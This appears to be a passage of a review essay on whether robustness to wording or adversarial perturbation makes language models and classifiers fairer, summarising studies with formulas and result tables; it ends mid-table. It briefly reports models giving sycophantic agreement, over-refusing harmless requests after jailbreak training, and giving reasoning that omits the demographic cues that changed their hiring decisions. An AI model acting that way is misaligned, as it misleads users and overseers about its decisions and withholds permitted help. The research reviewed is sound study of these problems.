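A language model that answers alike under different wordings may still treat groups differently, because it can give the same biased answer to every version of a question. Conversely, a model whose biases cancel out on average can still change its answer with the wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models for consistency across wordings and across demographic groups. Each model kept its verdict in at least nine out of ten cases when a moral scenario was reworded. Changing only a person's demographic group changed more verdicts for some models. DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without step-by-step reasoning, passed all ten rewording tests but gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten demographic tests. With reasoning switched on, it did worse on rewording,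 failing one test, and better on the demographic tests, failing only one. Ten scenarios are too few to give reliable rates.

Lim and colleagues made a larger change than a paraphrase, by putting the same stereotype in positive and in negative wording. They measured framing disparity (the bias score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording) for eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three tests:

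- BBQ gives a short scenario and asks which of two people did something. They used only scenarios that don't contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct.
- DoNotAnswer-Framed asks provocative questions about groups and counts harmful answers.
- 70Decisions-Framed asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve or to reject an insurance claim.

### What framing disparity measures on BBQ

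In one BBQ scenario, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with a phone. The negative question asks who was not comfortable using the phone, and the other question asks who was helping the other learn. The stereotyped answers are "grandfather" and "grandson". The bias score is

$$\text{Bias score}=(1-\text{acc})\left[2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right]$$

where acc is the share of "unknown" answers, $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name a person, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number that name the person the stereotype suggests. (Lim and colleagues print the total number of prompts where this formula has $n_{\text{named}}$. That would give a negative score to any model that is right more than half the time, and their tables contain many positive ones.) The formula simplifies to the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share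 that go against it. Multiplied by 100, it runs from −100 to 100.

A model that always answers "grandfather" scores 100 on the negative question and −100 on the positive one, so its average bias is zero and its framing disparity is −200. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 100 on both, so its average bias is as high as possible and its framing disparity is zero.

The two measures therefore capture different faults. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be the model's lead for the stereotyped person, meaning how much more often it names that person than the other one, under positive and negative questions. Then

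$$\text{average bias}=\frac{\ell^- - \ell^+}{2}\qquad FD=-(\ell^+ + \ell^-)$$

Average bias measures how much the question changes whom the model names, while framing disparity measures how much the model favours naming one person regardless of the question. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 on positive questions about disability and 28.1 on negative ones. It named the disabled person more often in both cases, but the scores have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the average of 7.4.

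Larger models did not always do better. Llama-3.3-70B scored −0.8 on positive questions about disability and 38.2 on negative ones. Qwen-2.5-72B did much better, scoring 1.3 and 11.1.

### Consistent but biased, or balanced but inconsistent

The next table shows cases from Lim and colleagues' results where the two measures disagree. On 70Decisions-Framed, the score is the average difference in the log-odds of a favourable decision between a group and the majority group, which for gender is men:

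$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{p_i(G)}{1-p_i(G)}-\log\frac{p_i(\text{men})}{1-p_i(\text{men})}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of questions, and $p_i(G)$ is the probability that the model decides question $i$ in favour of a person from group $G$. A result of zero means equal treatment.

| Model and test | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average | Framing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
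| Mistral-7B, BBQ, sexual orientation | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decisions, non-binary people | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.27 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-3-12B, decisions, non-binary people | 0.215 | −0.247 | −0.02 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BBQ, race | −2.2 | 5.5 | 1.7 | −7.8 |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are consistent across wordings but not fair. If Llama-3.1-8B would approve a man's request with a probability of 50%, its scores correspond to an approval probability of about 56% or 57% for a non-binary person, depending on the wording. Gemma-3-12B looks almost perfectly fair on average, but it favours non-binary people when asked whether to approve and men when asked whether to reject.

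A zero on this test can also be uninformative. Qwen-2.5-3B scored exactly 0.000 under negative wording for both gender groups and all four racial groups. It may have given everyone the same answer with the same confidence, like the useless model from the first section.

On DoNotAnswer-Framed, positive and negative scores can't cancel, because the share of harmful answers is never below zero. If a model averages 2% across the two wordings, the disparity between them can be at most 4 percentage points, so making answers harmless under both wordings also makes them consistent. All eight models gave more harmful answers under positive wording. For example, Qwen-2.5-3B listed reasons when Lim and colleagues asked why people without mental illness are useful, but when they asked why people with mental illness can never be useful, it called this a misconception.

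Some of the pairs differ in more than wording. "Why are thin people always so active?" is a less hostile question than "Why are fat people always so lazy?", and a sensible person might answer them differently. In one decision pair, about a security clearance, the negative version also changed the applicant's character references from good to poor. These differences could explain part of the measured disparity.

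### Making the model consider the opposite wording

DeFrame, the remedy that Lim and colleagues propose, uses prompts and involves no training. It has three stages:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it in the opposite wording.
2. The model reads both versions and writes a guideline for answering them consistently and fairly.
3. The model checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

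This takes four calls to the model per question. On BBQ, it reduced framing disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average across the eight models. In Llama-3.2-3B's answers about disability, the disparity fell from 41.4 points to 2.7.

These figures are weak evidence of whether robustness alone reduces bias, because the prompts include explicit instructions to be fair. The guideline has to state that traits such as gender, race and age must never affect the answer, and it has to recommend an answer such as "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. "Unknown" was the correct answer to every BBQ question in the experiment, so a model could score well just by becoming more reluctant to name anyone. BBQ also has scenarios that contain the answer, and testing DeFrame on those would show whether it makes models too cautious.

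A good score on these questions can mean little, as Falcon-40B's results show. Without DeFrame, the model answered "unknown" or refused at least 96% of the time, and its bias scores were all close to zero. Yet it gave harmful answers to 5.4% of the DoNotAnswer-Framed questions, about the same share as Llama-3.3-70B, which had much higher bias scores on BBQ.

Lim and colleagues also added the components of DeFrame one at a time, which gives a better idea of what consistency contributes. Each cell below gives the average bias, then the framing disparity, both as absolute values.

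| Model and test | No remedy | Self-revision | Guideline added | Opposite wording added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ, gender | 4.8 / 3.9 | 0.3 / 5.1 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, BBQ, gender | 17.2 / 6.7 | 4.8 / 11.7 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, BBQ, gender | 14.4 / 14.0 | 2.8 / 4.5 | 0.8 / 3.5 | 1.4 / 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful answers (%) | 4.7 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 3.5 / 1.0 |

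Self-revision, in which the model checks its own answer for bias, made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B much less biased on average but more sensitive to wording. The last column matters most because only that step shows the model the opposite wording. That step reduced the disparity in all four rows but did not reduce the average bias in any. In the last two rows, the model became more consistent but also more biased or harmful. Llama-3.1-8B did better on disability, where its average bias fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and its disparity from 3.4 to 0.2. Most of these changes are small, and the fairness instructions had already removed most of the bias by then. A cleaner test would show the model the opposite wording without mentioning fairness.

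Other prompting methods had mixed effects on DoNotAnswer-Framed. A simple instruction to avoid bias lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 4.7% to 3.7% but raised its disparity from 2.6 to 3.6 points. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to explain possible stereotypes before answering doubled its rate of harmful answers, from 4.7% to 9.5%, and nearly tripled its disparity. On 70Decisions-Framed, DeFrame itself raised the disparity between women and men for three of the eight models, though from low levels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the disparity rose from 0.036 to 0.126.

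### A bias score depends on the prompt

Changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can shift a bias score as much as many methods for reducing bias do. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models the same 2,016 BBQ questions about gender in nine formats that differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had upper-case or lower-case letters.

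On scenarios that don't contain the answer, each model's bias score, the same one Lim and colleagues use, varied by 4.6 to 12.1 points across the formats. On scenarios that do contain the answer, the score measures how much more often a model is right when the answer fits the stereotype, and it varied by up to 34 points. Putting four worked examples in the prompt usually made the scores steadier. For Llama-2-13B, the largest variation fell from 34.1 to 7.5 points. But Llama-2-7B's score on scenarios without the answer still varied by 8.5 points around an average of −0.5, so the model looked biased towards stereotypes in some formats and against them in others.

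The format also affected comparisons between models. Hida and colleagues correlated the 12 models' scores under pairs of formats. On unanswerable scenarios, the correlation ranged from 0.77 to −0.18, depending on the pair. A developer who chose the least biased model using one prompt might have chosen a different model using another.

The effects of anti-bias instructions also depended on the format. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between the effects of 12 such instructions under two formats ranged from 0.77 to −0.68, so an instruction that worked well in one format could do harm in another. Many of the effects were small, though, and some of the reversals could be noise.

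One model in the study, OPT-13B, came close to the useless model that passes every test. With four examples in the prompt, it changed its answer with the format on only 10% of questions, the lowest share of all the models, and its two bias scores were 0.1 and 0.0. But its accuracy was between 32% and 34% with three options, which is no better than guessing. When a scenario contained the answer, OPT-13B gave the same answer to opposite questions 97% of the time, although the correct answers were different. Llama-2-13B-chat was more accurate on those scenarios, at 55%, but it was also more sensitive to format and more biased.

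These models are several years old, but researchers still find that measures of bias depend on wording. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses a reliability check that other studies could adopt. The researchers randomly split each stereotype's paraphrases into two halves, score the stereotypes on each half, and check whether the two rankings match. They repeat this 200 times. A measure that fails this check can't reliably show whether robustness training has reduced a stereotype, because a change in its score might come from the choice of paraphrases.

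### When different people phrase the same question differently

So far, we have considered the demographic group of the person a question is about. But users belong to groups too, and if those groups tend to phrase their questions differently, a model's sensitivity to wording can itself cause unequal treatment. Robustness to wording has the best chance of making a model fairer in this case.

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) looked for this effect in *Prompt Fairness*, using the Adult income data. One language model rewrote each prompt as if a Black or white man or woman had asked it, and a second model, OpenThinker2-7B, responded with a prediction of a person's income range.

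| Supposed author of the prompt | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| White man | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Black man | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Prompts in the supposed style of Black women got the least accurate and most variable answers. Zhong and colleagues define sensitivity as conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer $\hat Y$ is once the prompt $X$ is known. This definition misses part of what they want to measure. For a given task $t$ and group $g$, the total variation in the answers splits into two parts:

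$$H(\hat Y\mid t,g)=H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g)+I(X;\hat Y\mid t,g)$$

The sensitivity score is $H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g)$, the variation in a model's answers to exactly the same prompt. The variation that comes from the wording is the mutual information $I(X;\hat Y\mid t,g)$. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but a different answer to every rewording, would therefore have a sensitivity of zero.

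Zhong and colleagues' comparison between groups avoids this problem because it measures how far apart the distributions of answers are. The largest distance was 0.16, between prompts in the supposed styles of Black women and Black men. They then had a model write several paraphrases of each prompt and took the most common answer. This reduced the distances to about 0.09 or less.

Majority voting doesn't require anyone to specify which group should get better treatment, so this result somewhat supports the idea that general robustness reduces bias. But the distance measures only whether the groups get similar answers, and it would also shrink if the answers became equally inaccurate for everyone. A more basic limitation is that a language model generated the four styles, which may reflect its stereotypes more than the way people write. One of the paper's illustrations uses a "valley girl"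 style. Prompts from real users would be a much better test.

Political opinions also affect how people phrase questions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness that gives a model requests written from opposing political angles and compares the answers. Such a test can detect a model that helps one side more than the other, but it would miss a model that gives the same partisan answer to both wordings.

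### A remedy that fails when the prompt becomes realistic

A model that is fair under one prompt may be unfair under another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates. The CVs were identical except for signs of race or gender, such as the name. In simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate worked well, and four open models each chose Black and white candidates at rates less than 2 percentage points apart.

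They then added the details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.)

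Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. When Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from the company description, a possible cause of the gaps, the gaps stayed about the same size. The models' explanations did not show that demographics had affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

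None of the added details was relevant to whether a candidate's race or gender should count. A test that only paraphrased the simple prompt would probably have missed the problem, because paraphrasing wouldn't have added a company description. Robustness to rewording therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay fair in a longer, more realistic prompt.

Changing the models' internal representations worked better. For each layer of a model, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average representation of texts about one group and subtracted the average for the other. After some rescaling, this gave a direction $u_d$ for each attribute $d$, here race and gender. While the model ran, they changed every representation $v$ to

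$$v'=v-\sum_d\left(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\right)u_d$$

The term $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the averages for men and women were 3 and 1 along the gender direction, every representation would move to 2 along that direction. The rest of the representation would stay the same if the race and gender directions were at right angles.

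The gaps then fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The directions came from simple artificial texts, yet they worked on real CVs. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly white university, a case that a name-swapping test would not cover.

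This is good evidence that a fairness method can generalise to new situations. But the researchers had to specify race and gender and provide texts labelled by group, as sensitive subspace robustness also requires, so the result doesn't support the claim in step 4 that robustness training can work without this information. Karvonen and Marks also covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

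### Training models to be consistent

Another way to make a language model robust is to train it to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary questions. They added a misleading cue to each question, such as a user's suggested answer, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. The training doesn't require people to supply correct answers. "Bias" in the title means the influence of such cues, and none of the nine kinds of cue they tested was demographic.

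The training generalised to some cues it did not include. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often than chance a cue led the model to a particular wrong answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
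| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the correct answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

This offers hope that robustness will remove biases nobody listed. However, Chua and colleagues also found that the model's answers did not become more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. They measured inconsistency as entropy, where one bit corresponds to an even split between two answers. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, and the control also scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower figure was possible. If learning to ignore a user's suggestion doesn't make a model less sensitive to paraphrases, there is little reason to assume that it makes the model less sensitive to race or gender.

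Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learns to ignore text that points to an answer. The training changed the influence of option order, which involves no such text, no more than the control did. The same might be true of stereotypes, because a name or pronoun is often a necessary part of the question, so deleting it would not produce a clean version.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models. They also tried a version that works on internal representations. It minimises

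$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\text{init},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2$$

where $h$ is the representation at word position $t$ and layer $l$, $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary prompt, and $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the same prompt with misleading text around it. The original model, before this training, provides the target. Like *AdvSumm*, this makes a model more stable at the level of its internal numbers, but it uses realistic changes to the text instead of the worst small perturbation.

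Both versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, by similar amounts. Training on the answers stopped far more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, than training on representations did. On one test, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two tests of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after training on the answers and 88.3% after training on representations.

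Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training assumes the model already behaves well on ordinary prompts and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe, so they kept only training examples where the original answer was safe. The same danger applies to stereotypes. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to six of ten wordings of a BBQ question and "unknown" to the other four. Training it to always give its most common answer would make it consistent but raise its bias score from 60 to 100. If only four of the answers had been stereotyped and the other six "unknown", the same training would remove the bias. The result depends on the model's initial answers, and someone has to judge which of those are fair.

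Irpan and colleagues' experiments covered sycophancy and jailbreaks, not demographic bias. Measuring gaps between demographic groups before and after the training would be a fairly easy extension. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats robustness to paraphrases and equal treatment of users as separate goals, each with its own training pairs. The pairs for equal treatment combine the same question with different user backgrounds, and the developer has to leave out questions where the background is relevant.

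## When does adversarial training leave group gaps in place or widen them?

Adversarial training can stop a group gap from growing when someone tampers with the inputs, yet leave the gap on ordinary inputs as large as before. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) separates the two effects most clearly. It compares men with women on the Adult data, where the task is to identify high earners, using models that did not receive a person's sex as an input.

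They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with three random seeds. Their test attack could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, in whatever direction raised the model's loss. The table gives averages over the seeds, first on unaltered inputs and then under attack. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means a higher rate for men.

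| Model and training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5 → 64.1 | 18.95 → 23.85 | 12.21 → 13.98 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0 → 71.9 | 18.48 → 19.18 | 17.32 → 16.06 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3 → 62.8 | 18.64 → 24.22 | 7.99 → 6.42 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5 → 74.2 | 18.30 → 18.89 | 8.74 → 9.87 |

After ordinary training, the attack widened the demographic-parity gap by about five points in both models. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of that increase in the logistic model and 89.5% in the network, but it narrowed the gap on unaltered inputs by less than half a point.

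Most of the growth under attack came from errors about men. Rivas and Frank's group rates imply that, under attack, the ordinary logistic model misclassified 27% of low-earning men as high earners, up from 10% without the attack. For low-earning women, the share rose from 2% to 7%. With adversarial training, the shares under attack were 13% for men and 3% for women.

After adversarial training, the logistic model's equal-opportunity gap on unaltered inputs rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The share of high earners it identified fell from 61.6% to 57.6% among men and from 49.4% to 40.2% among women. These averages are weak evidence by themselves because the gap varied by four or five points between seeds. But Rivas and Frank also report each seed's results under attack, where the gap was larger after adversarial training in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

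The choice of perturbations may be part of the reason. The attack never changed categorical features, which include occupation, marital status and whether someone is a "husband" or a "wife". Training against it therefore did not directly penalize reliance on the features that reveal sex most clearly. It may even have increased that reliance, because the attack made the numerical features less dependable. Some adversarially trained image classifiers similarly rely more on backgrounds. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. The training attack was also weaker than the test attack, moving each numerical feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so training against a stronger attack might have had different effects.

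### A steady gap can hide a loss

Rivas and Frank derive an identity that links the two gaps. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of men and women who are high earners, and let TPR and FPR take the same subscripts. A group's rate of positive predictions is $\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's and rearranging gives

$$\text{parity gap}=\pi_0(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)+(1-\pi_0)(\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1)+(\pi_0-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)$$

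The first term is the equal-opportunity gap, weighted by the share of men who are high earners. The second is the gap in false-positive rates, weighted by the share of men who are low earners. The third exists because more men than women are high earners in the data (about 31% of men and 11% of women), and it grows as the model gets better at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones.

The next table applies the identity to the logistic model on unaltered inputs. The last column is for a version with an added fairness constraint. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

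| Contribution to the parity gap (points) | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with parity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates | 3.8 | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| False-positive rates | 5.6 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Different shares of high earners | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.9 | 18.5 | 9.1 |

Adversarial training changed the model's treatment of women in two ways that nearly cancelled out in the demographic parity gap, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed both. The larger equal-opportunity gap added 1.6 points, while the third term fell by 1.9 points because the model had become worse at recognising high-earning women.

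### Halving the gap, mostly by levelling down

To reduce the gap itself, Rivas and Frank added an explicit limit to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\bar p_0-\bar p_1)^2\le\tau$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked training examples, and $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ are the average predicted probabilities for men and women. With $\tau=0.015$, the averages may differ by at most about 12 percentage points. Training now requires data on each person's sex, but making predictions does not.

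The constraint roughly halved the demographic-parity gap on unaltered inputs, to 9.1 points in the logistic model and 10.0 in the network. The rates, in per cent, show which groups gained or lost.

| Model and training | Men predicted high | Women predicted high | High-earning men identified | High-earning women identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 26.2 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 49.4 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 24.9 | 6.4 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
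| Logistic, with constraint | 16.5 | 7.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Network, ordinary | 27.6 | 8.9 | 65.2 | 57.2 |
| Network, adversarial | 26.7 | 8.4 | 63.5 | 54.7 |
| Network, with constraint | 20.3 | 10.3 | 52.3 | 61.0 |

About 90% of the reduction in the logistic model, and 78% in the network, came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. If a lender used these predictions to approve loans, the reduction would be mostly levelling down. With the logistic model, high-earning women would also do worse than under ordinary training, because the constraint reversed only half of their losses from adversarial training. With the network, they would do somewhat better than under ordinary training.

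The constraint also reversed the average equal-opportunity gap, from 17.3 to −3.0 points in the logistic model and from 8.7 to −8.7 points in the network. The logistic model's reversal is uncertain because one of its three runs still favoured men under attack. A stricter limit of $\tau=0.005$ cut the logistic model's parity gap to 1.3 points, but moved its equal-opportunity gap to −17.9 points and lowered its balanced accuracy to 61.1%.

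This happens because the identity's third term stays positive as long as more men are high earners and the model can recognise high-earning women at all. To bring the total to zero, the model has to favour women among high earners, low earners, or both.

Rivas and Frank also prove that demographic parity puts no limit on the equal-opportunity gap. Suppose half of each group are high earners, and a model is right about every man and wrong about every woman. The model predicts a high income for half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it identifies every high-earning man and no high-earning women.

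The experiments did not include a model trained with the parity constraint but without adversarial training, so the results don't show whether robustness makes parity easier or harder to achieve.

### Harder classes lose more accuracy

Rivas and Frank report that an earlier study on the same data, *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* (Sooksatra and Rivas, 2021), found that adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds. The newer results only partly match this finding. The average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps on unaltered inputs rose from 10.2 to 12.6 points in the logistic model, but only from 7.8 to 8.1 in the network.

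Much of the other evidence that people cite concerns image categories. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained classifiers on CIFAR10, which has the same number of photographs in each class. The table gives percentage error rates for the two classes with the highest errors after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

| Photographs and training | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
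|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Unaltered, adversarial | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Attacked, ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked, adversarial | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

On unaltered photographs, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points because the model got worse on every class, and more so on cats than on cars. Under attack, the gap grew from zero to 48.4 points because the model improved on every class, but less on cats than on cars. A wider robustness gap is not always a change for the worse, since a model that fails on everything has no gap at all.

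The error rate for cars also more than tripled on unaltered photographs, so part of the widening could just reflect the overall rise in errors. Xu and colleagues prove that this rise does not fully explain the widening in a simple case with two equally common classes, one compact and one spread out.

Suppose a classifier separates two classes using a single measurement. The compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that minimises errors is at −0.34, where the error rate is 4.8% in the compact class and 12.1% in the other. If an attacker can move every example by up to 1 towards the wrong side, the means are effectively −1 and 1. The classes then overlap more, and the best boundary moves away from the compact class, to 0.24. On unaltered examples, this move lowers the compact class's error rate to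 1.3% and raises the other's to 18.9%. The average error rate rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found a similar pattern and attributed it to similarity between classes. Networks confuse cats and dogs, for example, because the two classes share many features. The same classes had relatively low accuracy across different network designs, which suggests the cause is in the data. In one network, accuracy in the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training.

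Benz and colleagues then adjusted the weight of each class after every pass through the data, raising it for classes with below-average accuracy. With adversarial training, this reduced the gap between the worst class and the average from about 30 to 10 points, while average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. Accuracy in the worst class therefore rose from roughly 49% to 65%, so the gap did not shrink only because other classes got worse. Average accuracy under attack fell more, from 48.8% to 40.2%.

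Stronger adversarial training seems to widen the disparity between classes. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) reports that allowing bigger perturbations in training increased the differences in robust accuracy between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 published robust models and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger differences between their most and least robust classes. "Cat" was the least robust class in 76% of the CIFAR10 models.

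But a demographic group, unlike an image class, normally includes people with every correct label. The Adult data include both high and low earners of each sex, so moving the boundary between the two income classes does not by itself determine which sex loses more. Cresswell nevertheless relies largely on class-wise results to claim that adversarial training harms fairness.

The class-wise finding could still matter for demographic groups, because adversarial training might do more harm to a group with many hard-to-classify cases. In face identification, every person is a separate class, and a model could find people from one ethnic group harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues raise the concern that such systems could be less safe for some ethnic communities, but their experiments do not test this. The remedy would also be harder to apply to groups, because every training example has a class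 label but may not have a group label.

### Unequal robustness as a bias of its own

Groups can also differ in how easily a small change to the input alters a correct prediction. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For a group $P$ and a perturbation of size $\tau$, they measure it as

$$RB(P,\tau)=\left|\Pr\{d(x)>\tau\mid x\in P,\;y=\hat y\}-\Pr\{d(x)>\tau\mid x\notin P,\;y=\hat y\}\right|$$

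Here $d(x)$ is the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest decision boundary, and $y=\hat y$ restricts the comparison to correct predictions. In one of their illustrations, a classifier is right about every example, but a perturbation of size $\tau$ could change 70% of its predictions in one group and 30% in the other. The robustness bias is 0.4, but any measure that compares error rates shows no gap. If the inputs became noisier, for example because of a worse camera, the classifier could make many more errors on the first group than on the second.

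Nobody can calculate $d(x)$ exactly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it with two attacks, which give upper limits, and with a method that adds random noise, which gives a lower limit. They audited common image classifiers trained to predict age from photographs of faces, a task they acknowledge is questionable. Predictions for people labelled Black tended to be less robust than average in every design they tested, and predictions for people labelled Asian tended to be more robust. The estimates are rough. In a simple model where the exact distance is known, the noise method gave the right direction of the bias for 101 of 151 groups and classes, and each attack did so for 125.

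Gupta and colleagues cite this work in support of *AdvSumm*. The study supports the claim that developers should check whether a model is equally robust for different groups, which is narrower than the title's suggestion that robustness leads to fairness. The audited models had ordinary training, so the audit does not test whether adversarial training reduces any kind of bias. Nanda and colleagues reduced robustness bias by penalizing the difference between a chosen group and everyone else, but someone has to choose that group. They also describe their measure as "orthogonal and complementary" to the usual fairness measures, so improving one may not improve the others.

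In Rivas and Frank's experiments, adversarial training shrank the logistic model's robustness gap between men and women from 12.5 to 2.6 points but hardly changed the parity gap on unaltered inputs. After ordinary training, their attack overturned 18.9% of the model's correct predictions about men and 6.3% of those about women. After adversarial training, the figures were 3.3% and 0.7%. The model was less robust for men even though it predicted high incomes for them more often.

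### Does equalising errors make a model easier to attack?

Fairness training can also affect robustness. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_\theta(D)+\lambda\sum_{a}\left|L_\theta(D_a)-L_\theta(D)\right|$$

$L_\theta(D)$ is the average loss on all the data, $L_\theta(D_a)$ is the average loss in group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

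Their theory, like Xu and colleagues', uses a compact class and a spread-out one. It treats the two classes as the groups. In the earlier numerical example, equalising the error rates moves the boundary to −0.67, while adversarial training moves it in the opposite direction.

| Aim | Boundary | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.3% |
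| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 23.0% |

Equalizing error rates moves the boundary closer to the tightly packed class, where a small perturbation can push many examples across it. Tran and colleagues prove that, in this setting, examples are closer on average to the fair classifier's boundary than to that of any other classifier they consider.

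In further tests of neural networks on photographs of faces, a stronger penalty made error rates more equal but reduced the average distance to the boundary. Boundary errors, which are correct predictions that a small perturbation would change, were up to 9% higher than in a model without the penalty. A loss function with an upper limit reduced this conflict because it limited how far a few badly misclassified examples could pull the boundary.

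This conflict does not always arise. The theory assumes that the group is also the label to predict, and the face experiments used ethnicity or age as both group and label. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, where group and label were different, the parity constraint did not make predictions easier to overturn. The share of correct predictions that changed under attack fell from 2.4% to 1.9% in the logistic model and from 3.3% to 3.0% in the network. However, demographic parity is a different requirement from equal error rates, and the constrained models made more mistakes before the attack.

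### When the two aims align

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, argue that robustness and fairness can support each other. They imagine an attacker who alters inputs to widen the demographic-parity gap rather than to lower accuracy. If a lender's model favours Group A, this attacker would raise the scores of everyone in Group A and lower those of everyone in Group B. An attack on accuracy would instead lower the scores of people who would repay and raise those of people who would default.

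| Applicants | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
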